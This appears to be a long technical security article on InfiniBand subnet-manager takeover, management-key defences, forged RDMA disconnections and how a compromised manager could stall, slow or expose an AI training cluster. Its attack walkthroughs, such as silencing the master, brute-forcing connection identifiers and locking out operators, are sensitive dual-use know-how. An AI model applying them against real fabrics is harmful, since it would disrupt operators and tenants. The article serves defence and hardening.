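R could win the election, as in the example, or wait for the legitimate SMs to stop responding and then replace them. It could also ignore the election and send configuration commands directly. Switches and adapters check only the M_Key, if they have one, and obey any sender that supplies the correct key, whether or not it won the election.

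Schmitt even found an official command in Mellanox's switch software that, according to its description, "ignores all the rules governing SM elections". The command is meant for administrators, but it shows that an SM doesn't have to take part. An attacker who wants to change only one setting doesn't need an SM at all, since an ordinary diagnostic tool can send the command to change it. But the legitimate SM is still running and may reverse the change at its next heavy sweep. An attacker who wins the election or silences the other SMs avoids this.

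| Defence | Winning the election | Replacing a silenced SM | Sending commands directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_Key | Does not stop the handover, but devices reject the rogue's commands while the key protection lasts | Stops the attacker from disabling the SM's switch port remotely, but not from crashing the SM or unplugging it | Stops it |
| SM_Key | Stops the handover if the rogue does not know the key | Helps only if a legitimate standby remains | No effect |
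| Priority | Fails if the rogue has a priority of 15 and a lower GUID | Helps only if a legitimate standby ranks higher and the rogue follows the rules | No effect |
| List of allowed GUIDs | Stops the handover unless the rogue has a listed GUID | Helps only if a legitimate standby remains | No effect |

The M_Key is the most important of the four because it is the only one the devices themselves enforce. But an M_Key alone does not fully protect the election. A compares its priority and GUID with R's, but OpenSM's code does not check whether R has the devices' keys. A could therefore hand the subnet to an SM that cannot manage it.

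This would be worse than a failed takeover. R's commands would carry the wrong keys, which would start the devices' lease timers. A has the right keys but is in standby and no longer sweeping. If A also stopped answering the devices' traps, the leases would run out and R could read the keys. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this, and NVIDIA's SM may behave differently from the open-source code. An operator who sets an M_Key with a finite lease should also set an SM_Key or an allowed list, because either one can stop the handover.

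### The Air Force test

The only published takeover test is in Schmitt's thesis, written at the US Air Force Institute of Technology. The test network had three identical desktop computers and one Mellanox switch with twelve 56-gigabit ports. The third computer ran OpenSM as the master subnet manager.

Schmitt chose to silence the master SM by disconnecting it from the fabric. Standard diagnostic tools, run from another host, showed the SM's address and the switch port its computer was plugged into. Another command then disabled that port. The master could no longer answer polls, so a standby SM could take its place. Re-enabling the port restored normal traffic.

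The thesis puts the delay at 10 seconds or more. *Vulnerability Assessment of InfiniBand Networking* (Schmitt, Graham and colleagues, 2019), a shorter account of the same work, puts it at about 10 seconds. Neither gives the polling settings, but polling every 2 seconds with a retry limit of 4 would produce a wait of 10 to 12 seconds. On a network that polls less often, the attacker would have to keep the master silent for longer.

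Both accounts describe a malicious version of OpenSM waiting to take over, but Schmitt did not build one. The test made the master fail remotely, which showed that a host could force a change of SM, but it did not show what a rogue SM could do afterwards.

#### Whether the network had an M_Key

The thesis explains what M_Keys are for, but its descriptions of the test don't mention one. The result is good evidence that the switch did not have one, because disabling a port takes a Set command, which a switch with an M_Key would have dropped without the right key. The command in the thesis did not include a key, yet the switch disabled the port. The diagnostic tool could have read a key from a configuration file, as the tools at Los Alamos did, but nothing in the thesis suggests this. The key was almost certainly at OpenSM's default of zero.

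The test is therefore weak evidence about fabrics with M_Keys, where the attacker would need the switch's key to disable the port. An attacker who had that key could already reconfigure the switch directly, so a takeover would mainly help the changes persist, by removing the SM that might undo them.

#### Limits of the method

The method is also harder on some layouts. If the SM's computer is connected to several switch ports, the attacker must disable them all. If the SM runs on a switch, there is no single port to disable, and Schmitt warns that disabling all of a switch's ports might be impossible to reverse without physical access.

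The attacker also has to plan for the old master's return. In OpenSM's code, a master that finds a lower-ranking master on the subnet waits for it to hand over, polls it to check that it is still alive, and sends reminders. A rogue could presumably answer the polls and never hand over, which might keep the legitimate SM waiting indefinitely. This is an inference from the code, since the test did not cover it.

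As a defence, Schmitt and colleagues suggested comparing cryptographic hashes of the SMs' program files, so that an SM whose file differed from the others could not become master. This might catch a careless modification, but the attacker's own computer would report the hash and could send the expected value. It would also not stop an SM that ignored the election.

### What the SM_Key protects

NVIDIA recommends giving all legitimate SMs the same random SM_Key, so that a malicious SM without it cannot take over. In OpenSM, an SM with a non-zero SM_Key records an error and ignores any SM that reports a different key. An SM with an SM_Key of zero accepts any key.

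*OpenSM and Wrong SM_Key* (Rosenstock, 2005) pointed out that OpenSM used to shut itself down when it met an SM with a different key. One host with a wrong SM_Key could therefore have left the subnet without a manager. The same code accepted a key of zero from the other SM, so a rogue could have passed the check without knowing the real key. The later code fixes both problems.

#### How an attacker could learn it

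The SM_Key travels in plain text inside SMInfo, so secrecy depends on who can request that record and who can read it on the way. When OpenSM receives such a request, it checks the M_Key of its own port:

| Protection of the SM's port | Reply to a request without the right M_Key |
|---|---|
| No M_Key, or protection level 0 | SMInfo with the real SM_Key |
| Level 1 | SMInfo with an SM_Key of zero |
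| Level 2 or 3 | No reply |

On a fabric without M_Keys, anyone who can send an SMP to the SM can request its SM_Key and copy it into their own SM's configuration. An SM_Key protects against accidents, such as a colleague starting OpenSM on the wrong machine, but does very little against an attacker unless the operator also sets an M_Key at level 1 or higher.

Even then, someone tapping the master's cable could read the SM_Key in its replies to a standby's polls.

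#### Two masters at once

An SM_Key also cannot stop a rogue from declaring itself master. If A and R have different SM_Keys, A ignores R and stays master. If R runs ordinary OpenSM, it also ignores A, finds no other SM that it recognises and becomes master too. Both then send configuration commands to the same devices.

If the devices have M_Keys that only A knows, they accept changes only from A. If they have no M_Keys, they use the settings from whichever SM wrote to them last, and the two SMs could keep overwriting each other's routes and addresses. The subnet could then be unusable even though the SM_Key kept A from giving up the master role. Legitimate SMs can cause the same conflict if an administrator changes the SM_Key on one but not the other.

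### The allowed list and forged GUIDs

NVIDIA's SM can also restrict elections to a list of GUIDs and ignore takeover requests from SMs not on the list. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines*, the operator can enter either the permitted GUIDs or 0, which permits no other SM.

A listed GUID is weak evidence of identity on its own, because an attacker may be able to change their adapter's GUID. The attacker also needs to know which GUIDs are on the list, but SMs include their GUIDs in SMInfo, so these are hardly secret.

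Forging one takes more than a false entry in a message. OpenSM compares the GUID in an SMInfo reply with the one that the port reported during discovery, and it rejects the reply if they differ. R therefore cannot simply write B's GUID into its reply. The attacker has to change the GUID of R's adapter, and the result then depends on whether B is online:

- *B is online.* The SM finds two devices with the same GUID and isolates both. R does not become master, but the operator loses the backup.
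- *B is offline.* R has a GUID on the list and no duplicate gives it away. If R also knows the SM_Key and ranks higher than A, it can win the election.

Backup SMs are tempting targets because they can be offline for maintenance without a noticeable loss of service. A static topology file would stop R in the second case because it ties B's GUID to B's switch port. The allowed list is therefore much more effective when combined with a topology file.

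If the entry is 0, the attacker has no backup's GUID to copy. Copying A's own GUID should not help either, because OpenSM treats a reply with its own GUID as coming from itself and ignores it. However, the fabric then has no standby to take over if A fails. For an operator who doesn't trust the hosts, the better compromise seems to be two SMs on switches or dedicated machines, with their GUIDs listed and their ports fixed in the topology file.

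Each SM enforces its own copy of the settings. If A has an allowed list and B does not, R could wait until B becomes master and then win an election against B.

### Deciding whom to trust before sending a key

The SM_Key has a basic problem because an SM can prove that it knows the key only by sending it to another SM, which might be a rogue. Rosenstock similarly wrote in the 2005 discussion that an SM needs a way to know which other SMs it can trust before it fills in the SM_Key.

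M_Keys can leak in the same way. An adapter's firmware usually handles SMPs about its settings, but SMInfo requests have to reach the SM program. On a rogue's server, the attacker controls that program and so receives any M_Key in the request.

Oracle's answer is in US patent 8,713,649, which the patent office granted on 29 April 2014. Johnsen and colleagues propose that an SM should first judge the port where the other SM is running:

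1. A discovers the port and learns whether it belongs to a switch or an HCA.
2. A consults a configuration file, in the same format as the partition file. The file specifies both whether A can believe the port's subnet management agent and whether an SM may run there.
3. If the port passes, A may send requests that contain secret keys.
4. If it fails, A sends no secret keys and does not hold an election with the SM there. A carries on discovering and becomes master of whatever part of the subnet it can manage.

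The last step removes the weakness in the worked example. R could claim any priority, but A would not hand over, because R is on an ordinary server and the default is to distrust HCAs.

The design would also make SM elections depend on M_Keys. Trusted SMs would not hand over control to an SM with outdated M_Keys, since it couldn't manage the devices. The SM with the newest keys would eventually take control of the whole subnet if it also knew the older keys still in use.

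The main weakness of the patent's method is its first step, where A relies on what the remote port reports. The patent acknowledges that someone could install a modified driver that impersonates a switch or copies another device's GUID. It proposes two remedies, secure adapter firmware and public-key authentication. Public-key authentication is stronger in principle because it does not depend on the port's report being true, but the patent does not specify a protocol for it. Neither remedy would stop R from sending commands straight to the devices, so the fabric would still need M_Keys.

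### When no legitimate manager is running

All the election defences need a legitimate SM to apply them, so if A and B are both down, no SM checks R's SM_Key or looks for its GUID on the list. R finds no rival and becomes master. The only remaining obstacle in the devices is the M_Key, and a device's key becomes readable once the lease runs out.

A standby shortens this period but does not remove it. With the polling settings in the earlier example, B starts to map the subnet 50 to 60 seconds after A fails and then needs more time to reach every device. If an attacker sent wrong keys just as A failed, some leases could expire before B reached those devices, given NVIDIA's recommended lease of 60 seconds. A shorter polling interval or a longer lease would make this less likely. This is also an inference from the design, and an operator could measure the real delay by shutting down the master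 during maintenance.

B also needs the current M_Keys, which is why Oracle's switches share them with standby SMs.

#### Devices without a key

A new device, and possibly a rebooted one, has no M_Key until an SM installs one. While A is working, this gap is usually short because a new link triggers a sweep. If no legitimate SM is running, the gap lasts for the whole outage.

In a cluster of 10,000 servers that each reboot once every 30 days, for example, about two would reboot during a 10-minute outage. R could install its own M_Key on their adapters, with a lease that never expires. When A returned, it could not configure those ports until somebody restarted the servers or otherwise cleared the keys.

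The damage would be greater if a switch rebooted, since the rogue subnet manager could then load forwarding tables into it. Oracle's method of setting switch keys through a separate connection prevents this. The rogue manager might still claim an unprotected adapter, but it could not change the partition checks on the switch port connected to that adapter.

A power cut to the whole cluster is the most dangerous case, because thousands of devices may start without keys at once. The first SM to reach them can claim them, whether or not it belongs to the operator. Operators can give their own SMs a head start by starting them and the switches first, checking that the switches have keys, and then powering on the other servers. Once everything is running, they should look for ports that reject the SM's keys. Some may have kept a key from before the power cut, but a rogue SM could have claimed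 others.

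## Keys and limits for the other management services

Setting M_Keys and blocking SMPs at the servers largely stops hosts from rewriting addresses, routes and partitions, but neither defence covers GMPs, which hosts can still send. According to NVIDIA, the SMP firewall, an adapter setting that stops a host from sending or receiving SMPs, applies only to queue pair 0. GMPs go to queue pair 1, which servers need for legitimate work.

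Each service that uses GMPs therefore needs its own protection, usually a 64-bit key. Like the M_Key, these keys are plain access tokens.

| Service | What a forged message could do | Key | Separate key for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnet administration | Change another host's registrations | SA_Key | Subnet or tenant |
| Service records | Advertise a false server or delete a real one's entry | Service key | Service |
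| Vendor diagnostics | Read, and perhaps change, a device's internal state | VS_Key | Port |
| Congestion control | Slow traffic down or let congestion spread | CC_Key | Port |
| Fault notices between switches | Steer traffic away from working links | N2N_Key | Link |
| Performance counters | Reveal how busy a server is or erase signs of a fault | PM_Key | Not stated |
| SHARP configuration | Change how switches combine data | AM_Key | Subnet |
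| SHARP jobs | Interfere with one job | Job key | Job |
| Connection management | Break a connection | None set by the operator | – |

For the per-port keys, a switch counts as one port. Most of the effects in the table are inferences from what each service does, but researchers have demonstrated the last one.

Partitions partly protect all these services, because hosts without matching P_Keys cannot send each other GMPs. A host and a switch should also be unable to exchange GMPs if both are only limited members of the default partition. But every host must be able to reach the SA.

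### Subnet administration

The SA must answer hosts it has no reason to trust, so it can't demand a key for everything. Each request has a field for the SA_Key, which NVIDIA's UFM manual says the SA uses as follows:

- If the field is zero, the request is untrusted, which is normal for a host.
- If it matches the SA's own key, the request is trusted.
- If it has any other value, the SA drops the request and reports it.

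A host without the key can send zero, so the protection depends on what the SA lets untrusted requests do. By default, it allows a lot. A stricter mode, the SA Enhanced Trust Model, limits untrusted requests to joining or leaving multicast groups, asking for the path between two named ports, reading or changing service records, reading the SA's capabilities, and subscribing to notices other than the SM's security traps. Depending on other settings, it may also allow some requests for additional GUIDs.

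The SA silently drops everything else, so a program that relied on a forbidden request would time out, which is a good reason to test the mode before using it on a busy cluster. NVIDIA's guidelines list the mode as defence in depth, but NVIDIA's *Infiniband Runbook*, written for sites with several tenants, says that operators must enable it.

Administrators' tools may need the SA_Key once the mode is on, which creates more copies to protect. Since version 5.20, NVIDIA's SM has also written the key to its SMDB file, which records information about the subnet.

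#### Requests on behalf of another host

Suppose host C sends the SA a request to remove host A from a multicast group. The SA can detect this by comparing the port named in the record with the request's source address. NVIDIA calls a request to change another port's record a proxy request, and an operator can set the SA to drop untrusted ones. The manual's sample configuration does this but leaves strict mode off, so the SA would still accept the request. NVIDIA's guidelines recommend refusing proxy requests only where they have no legitimate use.

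The comparison works only if the source address is genuine. Earlier attempts to forge a LID had failed, but *NeVerMore* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022), a security study from ETH Zurich, showed that an administrator could change the LID of their own port with a standard diagnostic tool. The SM restored the correct LID, but this could take several seconds, long enough to send packets from the false address. Changing the LID requires sending a Set command to the adapter, so an M_Key should prevent it. The paper doesn't mention whether the test cluster had one.

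#### What a query reveals

M_Keys at protection level 2 stop a host from mapping the network with SMPs, but the host may be able to get much the same map from the SA. A NodeRecord query returns the identity and type of devices, including their GUIDs, and a PortInfoRecord query returns port settings. Someone planning to forge a GUID, as Warren did, could use NodeRecord queries to choose a victim.

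The strict mode refuses both queries when they are untrusted. It also refuses requests for a whole table of paths. An attacker could still ask about one destination at a time. At 100 queries a second, asking about 10,000 hosts would take less than two minutes, and each successful answer would include the destination's GUID as part of its longer address.

Version 5.27.1 of NVIDIA's SM, released on 3 June 2026, added a narrower option that blocks only NodeRecord and PortInfoRecord queries. The default still allows all queries, according to NVIDIA's *parameter changes*. The option could suit an operator whose software does not work under the strict mode, although path queries would remain open. The operator may also want to test whether the SA gives a tenant information about devices outside the tenant's partitions, because NVIDIA's description of the option does not cover this.

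#### Limits against flooding

Most managers start their own exchanges with devices, so they control how many answers arrive at once. Hosts start the exchanges with the SA, so it has no such control, and thousands of hosts may send requests together after a power cut. NVIDIA's *MAD Congestion Control* notes that the SA normally runs as a single active instance and can become congested. It describes a limit in the host's driver on the number of unanswered SA requests, with further requests queued. This helps with a surge from honest hosts, but a hostile administrator could presumably remove the limit.

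The SA therefore needs its own limits, and NVIDIA provides two kinds. The first, which is part of the strict mode, caps how many registrations each port can hold. The values in NVIDIA's manual are 128 multicast groups, 32 service records and 32 event subscriptions, and the SA logs and drops any request that would exceed them.

The limits apply separately to each virtual port, which weakens them. InfiniBand has about 16,000 multicast addresses. If every new group took one, 128 ports could use them all while staying within the limit, and an attacker might create many of those ports on a few adapters. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this.

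The second kind restricts how many operations a port can request per second. This would catch a host that repeatedly joined and left the same multicast group, which would never hold too many registrations but could make the SM update the switches with each change. The sample value is 0, which presumably means no limit, as it does for registrations. An operator would have to choose a number high enough to allow the burst of requests when a large job starts.

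NVIDIA's SM can also run with the SA turned off, but hosts would then need another source for paths and multicast membership.

### Service records

A service record tells hosts where to find a service. NVIDIA compares the system to a bulletin board that hosts in the same partition can read. For example, the program that manages SHARP posts a record so that other programs can find it.

If C posted a record with the same service name but its own address, some of those programs might contact C instead. Neither the strict mode nor the ban on proxy requests would prevent this, because hosts may post service records and C would be naming its own port.

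The service key closes this gap for services that the operator lists, with their keys, in a file. The SA accepts a new or changed record for a listed service only if the request has the right key. The keys in NVIDIA's example are 128 bits long. A service missing from the file has no such protection, so the operator needs to know which services the cluster's software looks up by name.

### Keys that each device checks

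Switches and adapters themselves check the keys for vendor diagnostics, congestion control and fault notices, as they do with the M_Key. The SM installs the keys, and a device that receives a wrong one notifies the SM.

Each of these keys has a single protection bit. The recommended value is 1, which prevents anyone from reading the key back. If the bit is 0, a device reveals the key in reply to a query. NVIDIA's release notes call 0 "unprotected" for the VS_Key. This is more accurate than NVIDIA's overview, which describes both values as full protection and says that 0 lets the service's manager read the key, because the device has no obvious way to tell the manager from anyone else.

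The keys also have leases, with the same trade-off between recovery and exposure. NVIDIA recommends 60 seconds, but the UFM manual's examples for the CC_Key and N2N_Key use 10. With that setting, an attacker would need to keep the SM from responding for only 10 seconds to be able to install their own key.

The SM leaves the devices' keys unchanged when a key's setting is 0 and clears them when it is 1. An operator who turns off an active key by changing its setting from 2 (enabled) to 0 could therefore leave old keys on the devices.

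#### Congestion control

When a queue builds up, an InfiniBand switch marks the packets that contribute to it. The receiving adapter then tells the sender to slow down. Congestion-control messages configure this process, so a forged one might make senders slow down too readily or not at all.

Once the CC_Key is enabled, a device accepts congestion control settings only with the right key. This is useful even on a fabric that doesn't use congestion control, because someone else could otherwise turn it on. One of NVIDIA's sample configurations therefore enables the key but leaves congestion control disabled.

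Schmitt's 2019 thesis calls the standard congestion-control tool "particularly susceptible" to abuse, because a local administrator on any host could use it to affect the entire fabric. The thesis suggests an attacker might put all traffic on one virtual lane, reduce a chosen lane's share of the bandwidth, or keep low-priority traffic waiting. It reports no test of these effects.

The examples also seem to belong to a different service. The SM sets the lane mappings and weights with SMPs, so the M_Key should protect them. An operator who set only the CC_Key after reading the thesis would leave them unprotected.

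Taranov and colleagues measured an attack on congestion control over Ethernet. They forged the notices that tell a sender to slow down, which required administrator rights. While they sent 10 million of these notices in 20 seconds, the victim's throughput fell from 2,713 megabytes per second to 0.04. The same flood aimed at a different connection on the device had no effect on the victim. They say the notices can be forged only with RDMA over Ethernet. A CC_Key would not have helped, because it protects the congestion control settings and not the notices.

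#### Vendor diagnostics and performance counters

The VS_Key covers messages that NVIDIA defined for its own equipment. Diagnostic tools use these messages to examine devices, and the guidelines also link them to NVIDIA's firmware tools. This suggests that some of the messages can change a device as well as read from it, but NVIDIA does not list what they can do.

Performance counters record traffic and errors. Someone who could read them might work out when another tenant's job was running, and someone who could reset them might hide a failing cable. NVIDIA describes a PM_Key that can protect both operations but leaves it out of its table of supported keys, and the UFM manual lists no settings for it. Unless a test shows otherwise, an operator should assume that only partitions protect the counters.

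#### Fault notices between switches

The SM can be slow to repair a route, so NVIDIA's switches can notify each other when a link fails and adjust their routes directly. The N2N_Key protects these notifications. NVIDIA's overview lists one key per link, but its UFM manual describes one per port.

A false warning could make switches avoid a working link and crowd the remaining ones. It might also have a lasting effect. After a warning, a switch stops using certain ports for a group of routes. By default it clears these exclusions, if they are no longer in use, once 180 periods of 30 seconds have passed without another warning:

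180 × 30 seconds = 5,400 seconds = 90 minutes

An attacker could keep restarting that timer by sending warnings, although a second timer forces a clean-up after 48 hours. This is an inference from the settings, and nobody appears to have demonstrated it.

The N2N_Key is off by default, so an operator who uses fault notices has to enable it separately.

### SHARP

When many processors train one AI model, each calculates gradients, the proposed changes to the model's parameters. The cluster must add these together before the next step. NVIDIA's SHARP lets the switches add them as the data passes through, which saves work for the servers.

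A program called the aggregation manager sets this up. NVIDIA's *SHARP in Public Cloud* warns that, without a secret AM_Key, a tenant's application could impersonate the manager and change the fabric's settings. The warning implies that tenants' GMPs can reach the switches, so relying on partitions to stop them would be unwise.

The operator chooses the AM_Key, and the manager installs it on all the switches. Because the whole subnet uses one key, anyone who learned it could reconfigure SHARP everywhere. NVIDIA recommends a lease of 300 seconds, five times as long as for the other keys.

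A switch that receives a wrong key drops the message and sends the manager a trap. NVIDIA says many of these traps may mean a tenant is trying to guess the key. The diagnostic tool ibdiagnet could also cause them, because it sends an AM_Key of zero unless the administrator supplies another, according to NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Security*. Guessing a random 64-bit key is as impractical here as it is for an M_Key.

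The servers in a job never need the AM_Key. The manager generates a random key for each job and gives it to the SHARP software on those servers. A tenant therefore cannot send messages for someone else's job, but the job key does not restrict a malicious server in the job.

SHARP can also treat each partition as a tenant. Servers outside a defined partition then cannot start jobs, and the operator can block particular partitions from using SHARP. By default an adapter can serve only one job, and each job needs at least two adapters, so a tenant with 64 adapters can run at most 32 jobs at once. If an adapter is a full member of several partitions, SHARP picks one arbitrarily and issues a warning.

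### One seed for several kinds of key

NVIDIA's SM calculates the VS, CC and N2N keys from a seed, as it does for per-port M_Keys. According to NVIDIA's guidelines, the SM uses the M_Key seed if the operator doesn't set a separate seed for them. The runbook turns on all three keys without setting a separate seed.

As a result, the M_Keys may be only as safe as the most exposed of the other keys. For example, an operator may copy the VS_Key to several machines for diagnostics. Someone who obtained one port's VS_Key could search for the seed just as they could with a stolen M_Key, and finding it would give them the M_Keys even if no M_Key had leaked. Nobody appears to have demonstrated this attack.

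If the calculation ignored the type of key, a port's VS_Key would be the same as its M_Key, which would be a worse problem. NVIDIA describes the keys as unique for each class of message, which suggests that they differ. An operator can confirm this by comparing the SM's M_Key and VS_Key files.

Setting a separate random seed takes one line in the configuration file. But one example in NVIDIA's manual sets this seed to 1, so anyone who copied it would get predictable keys.

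Regular key changes also solve the problem on devices that support them, because the SM then generates all four kinds of key from fresh random data. This scheme does not cover the SA_Key and AM_Key. A leak of either could affect the whole subnet, so an operator should plan to replace them separately.

### Forged disconnections

Programs often open connections through the RDMA connection manager, which is part of the kernel in Linux. The connection managers on the two hosts exchange GMPs to set up and end a connection. No key from the operator protects these messages. Instead, each side chooses a 32-bit connection identifier that ordinary programs can't see, and a disconnect request must contain both identifiers and the target's queue pair number.

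Taranov and colleagues found two flaws in the Linux version. The connection manager accepted messages from any queue pair, although genuine ones come from queue pair 1, which only the kernel can use. An ordinary user could therefore send it a forged request. The identifiers were also predictable:

identifier = seed XOR counter

Each identifier was the XOR of a seed and a counter. XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The seed was random but stayed the same until the kernel module was reloaded, and the counter went up by one for each identifier. Identifiers created at about the same time therefore differed only in their last few bits, so anyone who learned one could work out others.

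#### The tests

In the first test, the researchers copied the identifiers and the queue pair number from captured traffic. With these, an unprivileged user on a third machine could disconnect two other machines. The adapter kept the connection open, and only the program received a false notice that it had ended. But programs treat these notices as genuine and close the connection themselves.

The second test did without captured traffic. On a machine where the attacker had an account, a tool opened a connection between two of its own queue pairs and sent forged disconnect requests until one worked. It tried every value for the first identifier and assumed that the second differed in one of eight bits:

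2^32 × 8 ÷ 10 million requests per second ≈ 3,400 seconds

This agrees with the paper's report that the search took less than an hour. If the identifiers differed in more than one bit, the tool had to try again with a new pair. The result let the attacker estimate the identifiers of other connections on that machine. For a connection between two machines, the attacker would presumably need an account on both or captured traffic from one.

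Queue pair numbers were easy to guess. The researchers examined 31 adapters of five models (three from Mellanox and two from Broadcom), and after a reboot every adapter assigned the numbers in order from a fixed starting point.

The paper also applies the attack to remote storage. Two widely used storage programs reconnected automatically, but the paper warns of long interruptions. An attacker with an account on either machine could prolong them by using up all the connections that machine's adapter allows.

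The timed search ran on a Mellanox ConnectX-6 Dx, a 25-gigabit Ethernet adapter. The flaws were in software that InfiniBand also uses, so InfiniBand hosts were probably vulnerable too. Partitions should have confined an attacker to hosts with a matching P_Key.

#### Later fixes

The researchers told Mellanox, Broadcom and Intel about the flaws before submitting the paper. They proposed that the connection manager accept messages only from queue pair 1, and that programs confirm any unexpected disconnection with the other side.

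Linux has since blocked the attack at a different point. A packet for queue pair 1 needs a particular queue key whose top bit is 1. The InfiniBand specification prohibits adapters from letting programs choose such keys freely, but Linux allowed it until the kernel's maintainers accepted a patch by Srouji (2023) that stops unprivileged users from setting these keys. The patch does not mention NeVerMore, but it should prevent an ordinary user from sending the forged request.

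An administrator can undo this. A few months later, Haddad's *Add support to set privileged qkey parameter* proposed a command for a new kernel setting that gives unprivileged users access to these keys again, and Arch Linux's *RDMA-SYSTEM(8)* manual page now documents it. Operators should check that the setting is off wherever ordinary users can log in.

The patch also works only on the sender's machine. Users on a host with an old kernel could still disconnect programs on fully updated hosts in the same partition. The patch does not restrict a host's administrator or a bare-metal tenant, who could still send the forged request if they found the identifiers.

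## What a compromised subnet manager can do to a training run

An intruder who controls the authorised SM does not need to forge anything, because the SM's software adds the right keys to every command. The allowed list and the topology file both permit the SM's port. The SMP firewall must be off at that port, because the SM has to send SMPs to work.

In synchronous training, no processor can start the next step until the cluster has combined the gradients from all of them. A compromised subnet manager can therefore hold up thousands of processors by causing a fault at one port.

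| Power of the SM | Likely effect on training | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Switching ports off | The whole job stalls | Switching off a remote port is demonstrated; the stall is inferred |
| Assigning addresses | Connections break, or an attacker's server takes over an address | Disruption from address changes is documented; the takeover is inferred |
| Loading forwarding tables | Traffic gets lost, slows down or takes a path of the intruder's choice | The power is documented; the effects are inferred |
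| Filling partition tables | A server from outside joins the job's partition | Documented as routine administration; the misuse is inferred |
| Distributing keys | The operator can no longer manage the devices | Inferred |

### Stalls and restarts

A compromised SM could switch off any port, as Schmitt did in the Air Force test, even with M_Keys set. The other servers would wait for the missing gradients until the training software gave up. The job would then usually restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state.

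Suppose a job on 10,000 processors saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and needs 10 minutes to restart. A failure at a random moment wastes 15 minutes of work on average plus the restart time, or about 4,200 processor-hours. An intruder could do more harm by switching off a port 25 minutes after training resumes each time, because the job would never reach another checkpoint. The job would lose less if its software could drop a failed server and carry on.

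An intruder could also change other settings to stop a job while every link still appears to be up. Each connection stores the LID of the port at the other end, so changing the port's LID breaks the connection. Deleting a route from a switch or a P_Key from a port has much the same effect. These faults would probably take longer to diagnose than a dead link, especially because the intruder can edit the SM's log.

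### A slowdown that looks normal

A stalled job gets attention at once, but a slow one may not. In a common method of combining gradients, the processors pass data around a ring, and the slowest link sets the pace. If communication starts only when the calculation has finished, each step takes:

c + 2 × (N − 1)/N × S/b seconds

Here c is the calculation time, N is the number of participants, S is the amount of gradient data and b is the speed of the slowest link. With 2 seconds of calculation, 10 gigabytes of gradients and links of 50 gigabytes (400 gigabits) per second, a step on a large cluster takes about 2.4 seconds. Halving the speed of a single link raises this to 2.8 seconds, so 10,000 processors do only as much work as about 8,600 did before. Real jobs overlap much of their communication with calculation, which can hide some of the delay.

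A compromised SM could lower a link's permitted speed or choose routes that crowd many connections onto one cable. It could also reduce the maximum packet size. A fault in NVIDIA's UFM, since fixed, did this by giving adapters a maximum of 2,044 bytes when they joined a partition that allowed 4,096. NVIDIA does not report the effect on speed, but sending the same data takes about twice as many packets at the smaller size. An operator might notice a sudden drop in a job's speed but would find it much harder to recognise a slowdown present from the first day.

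### Reading data in transit

Because InfiniBand does not encrypt data, a compromised SM could expose a chosen job's traffic by routing it over a cable or switch that the intruder can observe.

To read the data, an intruder who controls the subnet manager also needs a tap, a compromised switch or a switch feature that mirrors traffic. The traffic does not pass through the subnet manager's machine, and a switch does not copy the packets it forwards, because its forwarding table lists only one output port for each destination.

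Multicast is an exception, because switches copy multicast packets. According to NVIDIA, the switches' tables change only after the SM grants a node's request to join a group. A compromised SM could therefore add the intruder's port to a group, and the switches would send copies to it. This would reveal little about a job that sends most of its data directly between pairs of servers.

How much an observer could learn depends on what crosses the cables:

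- *Weights* are the model's parameters. In fully sharded training, each processor stores a slice of them and collects the rest from other processors when it needs them. Someone observing all of one server's cables could then collect the whole model in a single step. A trillion weights of 2 bytes each make 2 terabytes, which eight 400-gigabit links can carry in 5 seconds. In other arrangements, each server handles only part of the model.
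- *Gradients* show how the weights change. Someone who already had the starting weights and the training settings, and who recorded every combined gradient, could work out the later weights.
- *Checkpoints* contain the weights and everything else needed to resume training. If they travel to storage over a separate network, the SM has no control over their path. If the training software encrypts them first, an observer cannot read them.

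Altering gradients in transit would be harder than reading them. Equipment on the path would have to change packets at full speed and recalculate their checksums, which is possible in principle because the checksums use no secret key. Losing or delaying packets should not corrupt a model, since reliable connections resend missing packets.

### An outside server in the job's partition

A compromised SM can add the job's P_Key to an outside server's adapter and to the switch port that checks that server's traffic. Oracle's software makes the same changes when it adds a legitimate server to a customer's cluster. The outside server can then send packets to the job's adapters, but this does not give it access to their memory.

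The SM cannot switch off an adapter's memory protection. NVIDIA says that the memory key check is built into the chip and cannot be disabled even with root access to the server. Taranov and colleagues explain that an adapter first checks that a packet's sender address and queue pair number match an open connection, and only then checks its sequence number and memory key.

Control of the SM probably helps an attacker forge the sender's address, because the SM could move a LID from one of the job's servers to the outside server. But the move would disconnect the real server, which might stall the job before the attacker learned anything. The NeVerMore tests showed that queue pair numbers are predictable. Trying all 16.8 million values of the 24-bit sequence number would take 29 seconds at the 582,000 packets a second used earlier for key guessing, but the expected number keeps changing on a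 busy connection. The memory key is the hardest to guess, because it has 32 bits and a wrong guess normally ends the connection.

Someone with an account on a connected server has an easier route. Taranov and colleagues showed that an unprivileged user could insert packets into another program's connection from the same machine. Packets contain the receiver's queue pair number but not the sender's, so the receiving adapter could not tell the user's packets from the program's. The attack worked on both InfiniBand and Ethernet, and it let the user read and write remote disks without permission. Checkpoints on such a disk would be exposed. The attack did not involve the SM, so securing the SM would not prevent it.

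### Locking out the operator

The intruder could install their own M_Key on every device, with a lease that never expires. Training could continue because data packets do not use M_Keys, but the operator could no longer repair routes or add servers.

An intruder trying to avoid notice might leave the keys unchanged and lower the protection level to 0. Even after losing access to the SM's machine, they could then use any host that can send SMPs to read the keys, until the operator restored the level.

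### Ways in through UFM

Administrators use UFM's web interface and API to assign ports to partitions, among other things. An attacker with a stolen administrator password can make the same changes without breaking into the underlying operating system. Some software flaws could let an attacker in without the password.

NVIDIA disclosed one serious flaw in UFM in November 2024 and five more flaws on 25 August 2026. Each has a CVE number, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability, and a severity out of 10. LTS marks versions with long-term support:

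| Flaw | Severity | What the attacker needs | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0130 | 8.8 | Access to the management network | 6.18.0-5; LTS 6.15.6-4 |
| CVE-2026-24170 | 8.8 | Access to the management network, and possibly an account | 6.24.1-5; LTS 6.23.20-3, 6.19.15 and 6.15.17 |
| CVE-2026-24169 | 8.0 | An account with low privileges | Probably the same versions |
| CVE-2026-24167 and CVE-2026-24168 | 6.8 | An administrator account | Probably the same versions |
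| CVE-2026-24166 | 5.1 | Local access to UFM's machine | Probably the same versions |

The severities of the last four flaws are calculations from their published ratings, using the standard formula.

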